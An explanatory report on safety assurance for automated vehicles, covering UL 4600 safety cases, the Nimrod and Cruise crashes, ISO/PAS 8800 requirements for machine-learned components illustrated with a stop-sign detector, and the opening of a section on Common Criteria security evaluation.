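A prompt can require a kind of evidence without requiring a particular result. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the draft that UL's panel voted on. A company that claims its vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well has to report at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects "ghost" objects that aren't there. The company can add other measures, and it must itself argue that the rates are low enough.

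Companies can also restrict the operational design domain, but they have to argue that the restriction works. In an example from the third edition's published scope (UL, 2023), a company excludes snow. Snow may still fall during a trip, so the safety case has to show that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for the occasional stopped vehicle to be an acceptable risk. A car that stops for its own safety can hold up an ambulance, a risk that is easy to neglect. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, though none definitively led to an injury.

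UL 4600 prescribes very little beyond this. It requires a few work products, including a hazard log, but Underwriters Laboratories (UL) leaves the design process and nearly all methods to the company. The standard also sets no pass mark, because UL excludes from its scope the question of how much risk society should accept, along with other legal, political and ethical questions.

UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and tells design teams to add hazards to the lists. A company could therefore address every prompt in the standard and still have an incomplete safety case. Few standards include such a caveat, but it is sensible for a technology whose hazards nobody can list in full. It also means that conformity is a weaker assurance than most buyers would expect from the UL name, which they know from tested products such as toasters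 and extension leads.

UL 4600's definition of "safe" adds to the difficulty, because it means having an acceptable remaining risk as the safety case defines it. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives latitude to whoever writes the safety case. In the shuttle example, the hospital chose the minibus as its benchmark, but the definition alone would not have prevented it from choosing a more dangerous one. The standard highly recommends that companies add up the risks from all hazards, though a company can decline if it gives a reason. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this step. UL 4600 also counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses, whereas the two ISO standards consider only injury to people.

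### Two assessments, neither public

UL 4600 requires the development team to assess its own safety case before an independent assessor does. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked whether the safety case was complete and whether each claim could be traced to its support, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The second edition also requires the assessor to judge whether the technical content is acceptable (Koopman, 2022).

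That change matters for a case like the shuttle, because an auditor who checks for completeness would find a sub-claim about stopping, a calculation and a report on 600 trials, and have no reason to object. Only an assessor who examines the substance would ask what month the engineers ran the trials.

The independent assessor may work for the company being assessed if the relationship is at arm's length, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. Nobody issues a certificate. The assessor writes a report on how far the company met the requirements, leaving out the contents of the safety case, and the company doesn't have to publish the report.

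### Indicators that show when a claim has become false

A safety case written before launch will contain mistakes, and UL 4600 requires companies to keep looking for them with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) describes an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to repair the argument. A measure of how smoothly the vehicle corners is not a safety performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

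The shuttle's operator might count how often the wheels slip during braking and set a threshold of one slip per 1,000 brake applications. If the wheels slipped three times in 200 one September morning, the operator would learn that the road can be slippery before October and could reduce the speed that day, before anyone was hurt.

Wheel slips are a leading indicator because they give warning before an accident, while collisions and injuries are lagging indicators. According to Ratiu and colleagues, a note in the standard rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. Another prompt encourages companies to compare the accidents predicted from their leading indicators with those that happened, and to recalibrate the indicators. This is a modest check on whether the measurements predict harm. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company can slow its vehicles, keep them out of certain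 areas or ground the fleet while engineers look for the cause.

When events are rare, crossing a threshold casts doubt on a claim but does not prove it false. Koopman and Kane discuss a company that tolerates one incident of some kind per 100 million km. If its fleet has one after 5 million km, the incident may be the one the company allowed for or the start of a trend. A fleet exactly at the tolerated rate would have an incident that early about 5% of the time, so a company that tracks 50 such limits should expect two or three early incidents even if all 50 claims are true. Someone still has to decide when the doubt is strong enough to stop the fleet.

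The opposite error, in which a claim is false but its indicator stays within the threshold, is more dangerous. Ratiu and colleagues point out that this can happen, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. They propose indicators for the indicators, one of which would register any accident that no lower-level indicator had predicted. This would expose a gap in the monitoring, but only after the accident. Like ISO 21448's shorter road test, leading indicators cover only what engineers have already written down, so engineers will probably first learn of an unforeseen hazard from a collision.

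### Evidence on whether safety cases work

Safety cases are much older than UL 4600, and their best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from design changes made decades earlier, and the safety case was the best opportunity to catch it. Haddon-Cave found that those who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than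 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, had endorsed the work without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, and a bored team can turn a checklist or a test programme into paperwork too. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson argued that engineers find more hazards when their task is to show how a system could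 cause harm. The shuttle's engineers wanted to show that it stopped for pedestrians, so they ran 600 trials in good weather. Engineers told to make it hit a dummy would have tested it in bad November weather.

Leveson also complained that most of the literature was personal opinion or advice on how to write a safety case, with little evaluation of whether writing one makes anything safer. Several research groups had devised techniques for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), by NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, found a similar lack of evaluation there. The inventors had rarely tested their techniques in controlled experiments or on historical cases, and usually offered one worked example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway constructed examples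 for which the techniques gave implausible results.

If an argument needs ten sub-claims, and engineers are 99% confident in nine and certain that the tenth is false, the average confidence is 89% even though the main claim has no support. Multiplying the figures gives zero, which is better, but fifty independent sub-claims at 99% each would yield only 61%. A company could therefore raise its score by describing its system in less detail.

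Their criticism applies to the numbers. An argument without numbers can still be useful, but the evidence for that is also weak. William Greenwell and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), collected faulty reasoning from real safety arguments, which shows that such errors get past professional authors. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether engineers who write no argument reason better or worse.

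Accident records can't show whether safety cases improve safety, because industries that adopted them often changed their inspections, management and equipment in the same period, and nobody can now separate the effects. An experiment on finding hazards would be more practical. Researchers could give 40 teams the same shuttle design with ten planted hazards, have half of them write a safety case and the other half try to break the design, and count the hazards each team found. If scores typically varied by about two hazards from team to team, 20 teams in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about two hazards between the group averages. None of the works described here reports such a trial. The arguments for and against safety cases therefore depend mainly on plausibility and professional experience.

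### Attempts to build doubt into the argument

Defenders of safety cases have mostly accepted Leveson's point about bias and tried to build in safeguards against it. One safeguard is an independent challenger, a role UL 4600 strengthened in its second edition. This can fail, as it did with the Nimrod, which nominally had an independent adviser. A challenger needs time, access to the evidence and the power to delay a launch, and an assessor paid by the company may struggle to delay one.

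Another remedy is to make authors record defeaters in the document, along with their answers. *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, develops this into a stricter method. Authors must justify each step from sub-claims to claim, search actively for defeaters and record their answer to each one, which might be a design change, new evidence or an admission that a small risk remains. They may stop when no unexamined doubt remains that could plausibly change the decision.

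Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. By that standard, the June trials were almost worthless as evidence about autumn, because a shuttle would pass them whether or not it could stop on wet leaves. If a good shuttle would pass a set of November trials 95% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds that the shuttle is good by 9.5. A reviewer who applies this standard would give a few dozen successes on a wet road more weight than the six hundred in June.

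This counters confirmation bias fairly well where reviewers know the subject. It helps less with ignorance, because nobody can record a defeater that hasn't occurred to them. UL 4600's lists reduce that problem by collecting what other teams have learned, and its indicators catch some of what the lists omit. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken, because it refers to a given operating environment and public roads keep changing.

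### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A serious crash in San Francisco gives some idea of what such a standard can and can't do. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, commissioned two investigations of the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into a single timeline.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street against the pedestrian signal, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because it predicted she would be clear in time. She then stopped in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The paths the robotaxi had predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account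 for the possibility that two other road users might collide. It would have avoided her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane, but it braked later and struck her at 18.6 mph.

The car stopped with the woman underneath. Its software had lost track of her and misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged her 20 feet. It had requested help from Cruise's remote staff but started moving before they connected. One of its side cameras had her legs in view throughout. The car finally stopped because its wheels were slipping, which its software did not link to a person. The woman survived with severe injuries.

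Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the crash is a clear example of functional insufficiency. Several UL 4600 topics are relevant to it. According to UL, the second edition, published 18 months before the crash, revised the requirements for object tracking. The standard also covers incomplete training data, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the software had apparently never learned from images of legs protruding from under the car. Pulling over after a crash is a safety measure that carries its own risk, like stopping in a lane because of snow. A safety case would need to argue that the car can tell when it is safe to move, and an obvious defeater is that someone may be underneath.

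It is less certain that Cruise would have written that defeater down. During the first analysis, its staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A team with that attitude could answer a prompt about trapped pedestrians by writing that such cases are rare. A good independent assessor might have rejected that answer, since people do get hit and thrown into other lanes. Koopman suggests, only as a possible explanation, that the city's complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic pushed the design toward moving out of the lane after a crash.

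The crash is evidence that the standard's topics are relevant, but whether conforming to UL 4600 would have prevented it remains a matter of judgement. The investigations can't resolve this, because both excluded safety engineering practice from their scope. They do not establish whether Cruise's own safety case covered such a crash, or whether an assessor had ever challenged that safety case.

Cruise's conduct afterwards is harder to excuse as a failure to foresee a hazard. By 3:45 the next morning, at least 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise kept its cars on the road, citing its overall safety record and the rarity of the event. It left the dragging out of its first two reports to the federal road safety regulator and showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging began. It showed state officials a longer version but did not point out the dragging, and they apparently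 missed it. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and many of its leaders, including the chief executive, lost their jobs.

Safety performance indicators would have been little use to managers who reasoned in this way. Cruise had already been warned in August, when one of its cars collided with a fire engine on an emergency call and California limited the size of Cruise's fleet. Cruise kept expanding within that limit. UL 4600 does cover safety culture, but Ratiu and colleagues list the prompt to measure it as highly recommended, so a company can decline to measure it if it gives a reason. And since the standard doesn't require companies to disclose anything to the public, a company could conform to it and still withhold a video from reporters.

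### Who uses the standard

There is little public evidence that organisations use UL 4600, and most of it consists of expressions of support. In October 2020, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) showed a slide listing 13 organisations under the heading of industry support, including Aurora, Baidu, Intel, Nissan, Uber's self-driving unit and three insurers. Cruise and Waymo were not on the slide. Fratrik and Nneji both worked for Edge Case Research, which had helped UL write the standard, and some of the listed organisations had sat on the panel that approved the text. Expressing support also takes much less effort than conforming to the standard.

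Uber's self-driving unit published a safety case framework in July 2019, before UL 4600 came out. Nat Beuse, its head of safety, told Mobility Engineering that anyone using the standard would have work to do. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard" and describes its approach, but does not claim that Waymo conforms to it.

Engineers still treat UL 4600 as a working guide. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents it as one of two frameworks that fill gaps left by ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for vehicles with higher levels of automation. The paper is some evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that any vehicle on the road has passed an assessment.

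Some companies may have passed one without announcing it, as the standard allows. That privacy probably made it easier for developers to accept UL 4600, but researchers would have to find out which fleets conform before they could study whether those fleets crash less often.

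## ISO/PAS 8800: safety requirements for machine-learned components

ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has so many uses in vehicles, and the state of the art changes so quickly, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all protective measures. ISO concentrates instead on principles that help a manufacturer write an assurance argument for its own project. UL 4600 requires such an argument for a whole vehicle, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies the idea to the parts that engineers train, such as a network that finds road signs in camera images.

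ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out because they do not need to perceive their surroundings. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance.

### Required steps and optional methods

Clauses 7 to 15 each contain a subsection of general requirements, and seven of the nine subsections are about a page or less. Most of the remaining text is explanation and examples. Eight annexes fill another 56 pages. All are informative, so a manufacturer can disregard them and still conform. They include an example assurance argument, a set of architectural and development measures, and typical performance metrics for machine learning.

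*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), a British Standards Institution (BSI) guide by Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, restates many of the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. Manufacturers must define a lifecycle for their datasets, trace the requirements on data to safety requirements, and justify their choice of AI technology. Every test of a component must have a pass/fail criterion, which the manufacturer chooses. Other requirements leave much to judgement. For example, design measures must be "sufficient", and test cases must verify the safety requirements "adequately".

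This division suggests that by 2024 the committee could agree on the steps a careful team should take and the records it should keep. It did not make any particular metric or design measure compulsory for every project. ISO doesn't explain the division this way, though, and some annexes may just hold material that was too long for the main text.

### How a learned component comes to cause harm

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model of AI errors, which engineers use to derive safety requirements and protective measures. ISO 21448 already describes how a triggering condition turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, and the causal model adds the root causes of the insufficiency. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists the safety requirements, the datasets and the design of the AI model as possible sources of these causes.

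Suppose a team trained a sign detector on very few images of heavy rain. This root cause makes the detector unreliable on wet signs, which is a functional insufficiency. A downpour then triggers an error (the detector misses a stop sign), and the car drives into the junction.

The remedy depends on the root cause. If the team forgot to collect images of rain, it can collect them. If the safety requirements never mentioned rain, the team has to correct those first, or the next dataset will probably have the same gap. More images won't help much if the network is too small to learn from them. The causal model also classifies errors by their effect on safety, because many do no harm. For example, a car can miss a stop sign on a side road it is not taking without endangering anyone.

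### The lifecycle of a learned component

Engineers responsible for the whole vehicle first analyse its hazards and risks and assign safety requirements to the AI system. ISO excludes this analysis from ISO/PAS 8800. An AI system contains one or more components, such as a trained model and the code that prepares its input. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO 26262 still covers ordinary software in the system, such as code that resizes images.

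The AI team then defines the input space, which covers the situations the system has to handle, such as types of road and weather, and the form of the data, such as image resolution. The team refines the safety requirements until it can test them, and derives data requirements from them. It also has to analyse the datasets for gaps that could cause the system to violate a safety requirement. Werling and colleagues observe that the focus of safety work shifts from the implementation to data and tools.

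At the design stage, the team can make safety depend less on the trained model. Skoglund and colleagues describe an electric car in which a model estimates the battery's charge. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. A simple monitor without AI checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. Engineers can verify the monitor with conventional methods, but unless it catches every dangerous failure of the model, the model itself still has to meet part of the safety requirement.

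The team next verifies the AI system against its safety requirements and validates it as part of the larger system. If the AI system meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the team must report this to the vehicle engineers, who can restrict where the function operates, add another kind of sensor, or revise the requirement.

After launch, the manufacturer collects field data and may retrain the model. It has to approve the modified system again before release, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* explains. ISO/PAS 8800 also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Re-evaluation is useful even if the model stays the same, since a road authority might introduce a new sign. It could also catch changes that indicators like UL 4600's would miss because nobody chose to measure them.

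### Numbers and reasons in the stop-sign example

The assurance argument combines quantitative targets with qualitative reasons, and ISO/PAS 8800 describes their roles in a subsection of about a page. An assessor can see from a measured score how a component performed on certain images, but the manufacturer still has to explain why the target is strict enough and why those images resemble what the car will encounter.

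Hawkins, who sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's, illustrates the process with a stop sign detector. Engineers start with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles (he gives no figure) and convert it into a permissible chance of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they then decide how many of those frames the detector needs to get right.

The detector therefore has three safety requirements. It must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m. It may report a stop sign in no more than about 1% of frames where there is none. It must also place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

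Hawkins combines the three in a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure is calculated from precision (the share of reported signs that are real) and recall (the share of real signs that the detector reports). If 1,000 frames each contain one stop sign, and the detector reports 960 signs, of which 930 are real, its recall is 93% and its precision is about 97%.

The detector gives each report a confidence score, and engineers choose a cut-off above which the car uses the report. A lower cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall for every possible cut-off, and a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all types of sign in the test.

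Testers also need a rule for deciding whether the detector has reported a sign in the right place. They draw a box around the real sign and divide the area it shares with the detector's box by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio is called intersection over union. If both boxes are 20 by 20 pixels and one is shifted 5 pixels to the side, the shared area is 300 pixels and the total is 500, so the ratio is 0.6. A report commonly counts as correct at 0.5 or more.

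A detector could meet the combined target and still violate the separate requirements. Suppose it finds 90% of the signs with no false reports and misses the other 10% at every cut-off. Its average precision is 0.90, which meets the combined target, but it misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.

The requirement on position has a similar problem. A car might estimate a sign's distance from the size of its box. For a sign 80 m away, a centred box with 71% of the true width and height has an intersection over union of 0.5 and counts as correct. The car would then place the sign about 113 m away, 33 m too far. A good map or a laser sensor could correct this, but the argument would have to include that correction.

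Hawkins recognises that engineers must justify the 0.90 by relating it to the three requirements. For position, he asks them to show that a box that fails the overlap test also fails the distance requirement. A safety argument needs the converse, that every box that fails the distance requirement also fails the overlap test, because otherwise a badly positioned box can pass the overlap test.

### German images for British roads

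Hawkins's detector is meant for British roads, but it is trained on about 52,000 images from Germany, covering 43 classes of sign. The team removes signs that do not apply in Britain, but the dataset still lacks the signs that Britain has and Germany does not. Stop signs are little affected, since both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. The gap is a bigger problem for the example's requirement of an equal number of samples for every sign in the British regulations, which define far more than 43.

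The dataset must also represent each viable combination of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured view and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if every class of sign must appear in each. Some are impossible, such as strong glare in thick fog, but the total exceeds the number of images in the dataset. The team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones, which staff check by sampling.

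The images also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its description matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. According to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), that benchmark has 51,840 images in 43 classes, and its training images come in groups of 30 showing the same sign. If the whole set follows this pattern, it shows about 1,700 signs, or 40 per class on average.

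*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the uncertainty in a detector's measured miss rate. If a detector misses a share m of N independent test images, the upper bound on its true miss rate is m + z√(m(1 − m)/N), with z = 2.58 for 99% confidence. A detector that misses 5% of 1,000 independent images has an upper bound of 6.8%. If the 1,000 images show only 33 signs, and the detector gets each sign either always right or always wrong, N is effectively 33 and the bound rises to about 15%. To use the formula, an engineer has to judge which case is closer to the truth.

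### Artificial fog

Hawkins wants the detector to find stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. His test uses a method from *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which blends each pixel with a fog colour. At haze level ε, the new pixel is (1 − ε) times the old pixel plus ε times the fog colour, so level 0 leaves the image unchanged and level 1 turns it into a solid colour. Hawkins's detector keeps its mean average precision at 0.90 or more up to level 0.5.

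Testing on hazy images can change which model a team should choose. Paterson and colleagues compared networks that classify speed-limit signs. The most accurate network on clear images classified 98.8% of them correctly, but a network that scored 98.4% on clear images did better when the haze level exceeded about 0.7.

The weather that a haze level represents depends on distance, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Suppose contrast fades exponentially with distance, and visibility is the distance at which 5% of it remains. For a sign 80 m away, level 0.5 then corresponds to a visibility of about 350 m, which is thin fog. With a visibility of 100 m, the same sign would be at level 0.91, far beyond the range in which Hawkins's detector met its target. In that fog, the level would fall to 0.5 only when the car was about 23 m from the sign.

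The haze test also includes no comparison with human drivers. A manufacturer could add one by showing people the same images, or could restrict the function to thinner fog. Hawkins mentions that the AI team might negotiate such a limit with the vehicle engineers.

### From missed frames to missed signs

Even on a clear day, the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames does not determine how many signs the car misses. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and its camera takes ten frames per second. The camera records 20 frames as the distance shrinks from 80 m to 52 m, which still leaves enough room to brake comfortably.

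If the detector misses 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing a sign in all 20 frames is 0.05^20, or about 1 in 10^26. If the misses are fully correlated, the detector sees a given sign in every frame or in none, so it misses 1 sign in 20. The table adds a case in between and assumes that the car passes 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles.

| Pattern of misses | Missed frames | Chance of missing a sign in all 20 frames | Missed signs per 1,000 miles |
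|---|---|---|---|
| All misses independent | 5% | About 1 in 10^26 | Practically none |
| 1 sign in 100 always missed, about 4% of other frames missed at random | 5% | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 sign in 20 always missed, all others always seen | 5% | 1 in 20 | 25 |

All three detectors have the same per-frame score and meet the requirement. A car with the first would almost never miss a stop sign, while a car with the third would miss one every 40 miles.

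In practice, detectors miss some objects for a single frame and others for several frames in a row. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that a detector misses in one frame but finds in the frames before and after. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) states that detections close together in time are highly correlated. In one of its examples, a detector loses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light. If a tracking program treats misses as independent, with a 5% miss rate, its estimated probability that the car exists falls from 99.9% to 11%. With a model of persistent misses, it falls only to 87.5%.

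The pattern of misses depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame because the drops move, but they treat errors caused by a reflective surface as dependent because the surface stays the same throughout the approach. A branch half hiding a stop sign is more like the reflective surface.

The car also cannot brake every time the detector reports a stop sign in a single frame. If 1% of frames produced false reports, it would brake for a nonexistent sign about every ten seconds. It has to wait for several detections, which helps if false reports are random but not if the detector mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign in every frame.

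Hawkins leaves the system architect to decide how many frames of detection each sign needs. The assurance argument therefore has to include a claim about runs of missed frames, supported by evidence from a vehicle's full approach to each of many different signs. Even if the detector found all 40 signs in an average class of the German data, the true rate of missed signs could be as high as 7.5%, at 95% confidence. To support a rate of 1 in 1,000, a team would need to test the detector on about 3,000 different stop signs without a miss.

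A better requirement would limit runs of misses directly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) includes one for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one frame. A detector with independent misses in 5% of frames would fail, because it would miss two or more frames in about 2.3% of sequences. The third detector in the table would also fail. The requirement is still weaker than a limit on missed signs or pedestrians, because the permitted 1% of bad sequences could all involve the same few people.

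The full safety case is also public. It needed 34 pieces of evidence, even though the system only had to handle at most one pedestrian, on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic. A safety case for city driving would take far more work.

### Who breaks down the risk

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken down the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each AI component. They say this has not happened for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves that step to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so the vagueness that Werling and colleagues criticised in ISO 21448 also affects ISO/PAS 8800.

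ISO made this choice because a component's risk limit depends on the rest of the car, so the component team can't set its own.

Salay and colleagues proposed a way to break down the risk three years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. For each type of hazard, they multiply how often the situation occurs, how often the component then makes a dangerous series of errors, and how often such a series ends in a crash. They then add up the results, with an allowance for unlisted hazards.

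In the stop-sign example, suppose society tolerates one collision from a missed sign per 10 million miles, and the car passes 5 million stop signs over that distance. If 1 missed sign in 50 leads to a collision, the car is allowed to miss 50 signs, or 1 in 100,000. Engineers could then work out which runs of missed frames would exceed that limit. The limit depends on the 1-in-50 figure, which they would have to estimate from simulation or traffic data. That figure could differ between a village and a city centre.

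Salay and colleagues suggest basing the allowance for unlisted hazards on a US list of crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. They note that this assumes data on human drivers also apply to automated ones. A network may fail in ways that no human driver does, so an allowance of 0.6% could be far too low.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework*, engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm propose instead to measure in tests the risk that a component's errors create, compare it with a limit for the whole vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the component's targets until the car meets that limit. Their example is a module that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is permitted, and which is allowed one false classification in ten hours. At 100 km/h, that is one per 1,000 km,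 so no more than 1 in 1,000 false classifications could lead to an undesired event if the car is to meet the limit.

Werling and colleagues themselves model the errors of each component, simulate many trips, and estimate the risk for the vehicle as a whole. These methods weaken the objection for a manufacturer with good data and skilled statisticians. A manufacturer could also conform to ISO/PAS 8800 with a poorly founded target if its assessor accepted the justification.

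### What to achieve and how to verify it

Hodge and colleagues also criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for specifying what a manufacturer has to achieve, but not how to verify or quantify it. They add that precision and recall on a fixed set of images can hide poor performance in particular conditions. For example, a detector that finds 95% of stop signs overall might find only half of those in low sun.

The committee could reply that a compulsory method would soon be out of date. ISO gives much the same reason in the introduction for leaving out detailed requirements. Manufacturers also have plenty of methods to choose from. Skoglund and colleagues list seven, including tests with added noise, searches for inputs that cause errors, and cases designed by experts.

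This is a fair reason to leave the method open, but a less convincing one for leaving out minimum reporting rules. ISO could have required every manufacturer to report how many different signs its test images show, or its results for each weather condition, without prescribing how to train or test a network. Similarly, UL 4600 requires rates of missed and imaginary objects without setting limits for them.

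### Driving models without separate parts

Some developers train one network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Such an end-to-end model has no separate sign detector whose output could be given a target, such as detecting signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins's restatement of the requirements calls for tests of components "that can be tested stand-alone" as well as of the integrated system. Testers of an end-to-end model may be able to run only the integrated-system tests.

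This is an improvement in one respect, because testers would count how often the car stops at a stop sign and would not need to infer missed signs from missed frames. But they would lose the reduction in testing that comes from testing parts separately, which is a hundredfold in Werling and colleagues' three-sensor example.

Engineers would also find it harder to use redundancy. ISO 26262 lets them lower the safety requirements on individual parts if several parts do the same job, as *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes. This method requires parts that are independent and different from one another, which a single network does not have.

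Developers could train the network to list the signs it detects as an additional output, and testers could score that list. A good score would not prove that the network uses the same information to steer and brake, so the car might still drive past a stop sign that the network had listed correctly.

A separate monitor, as in the battery example, would be a stronger safeguard. The battery's monitor can be simple because voltage and temperature are direct signs of danger. A monitor for missed stop signs needs its own way to locate the signs. A map would work for permanent signs but would miss temporary ones at roadworks. If the manufacturer used a second network instead, that network would need its own target, and engineers would again have to work out how many missed frames add up to a missed sign.

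## Common Criteria: evaluating security that cannot be measured directly

Engineers can estimate how often a stop sign detector misses signs by testing it on enough of them, but an encrypted USB drive has no such failure rate to estimate. It may withstand a million wrong passwords and then reveal its contents to the first person who finds a flaw in its chip. That person can then use the flaw on every drive of the same model. The drive's security depends on what attackers know and can afford, which changes after the drive leaves the factory.

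Because security cannot be measured directly, the Common Criteria separate what a maker claims a product does from how thoroughly somebody has checked the claim. Functional requirements cover the claim, for example that an encrypted drive erases its key after ten wrong PINs. Assurance requirements cover the checking, for example that a laboratory reads the source code and tries to break in. ISO/IEC publishes a catalogue of each, and makers choose from both. A simple product can therefore undergo a much stricter check than a product with dozens of security features.

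The US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of their cover, combined features and scrutiny in a single scale. A product without the features that military secrets need, such as classification labels on files, could not reach the upper classes however carefully anyone examined it. In the early 1990s, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom rated the two separately in their own criteria, called ITSEC. The Common Criteria drew on both the Orange Book and ITSEC, and kept the separate ratings.

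### One drive from claim to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell its encrypted drive to a government department that buys only certified drives. The company first defines the target of evaluation, meaning the exact hardware, software and manuals that evaluators will examine. Here the target includes the drive's chip, firmware and user guide, but not the computer the drive plugs into.

The company then writes a Security Target, which lists the threats the drive should withstand, such as a thief who finds a lost drive, and the conditions the company assumes, such as a computer free of spyware. It also lists the functional and assurance requirements. If spyware copies the PIN as the user types it, the drive has failed to protect the user but still meets its Security Target.

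A Protection Profile sets security requirements for a class of products, such as encrypted drives. A group of buyers and makers could write one, and each maker could then claim that its Security Target conforms to it. Without a profile, each maker chooses its own threats and assumptions, and a buyer who wants to compare two drives has to read both Security Targets closely.

Assurance requirements usually come in packages called evaluation assurance levels (EALs), numbered 1 to 7. The 2022 revision of the criteria kept all seven (atsec, 2024).

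| Level | Official name | What evaluators examine, roughly | Attackers the product should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Behaviour, compared with a description of the interfaces | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Outline of the design and the maker's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests and controls on the development site | Basic |
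| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design and source code | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design in a notation with fixed rules, such as state diagrams | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Mathematical model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proofs about the design | High |

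A higher level adds no security features to the drive. It means that evaluators saw more evidence and tried stronger attacks.

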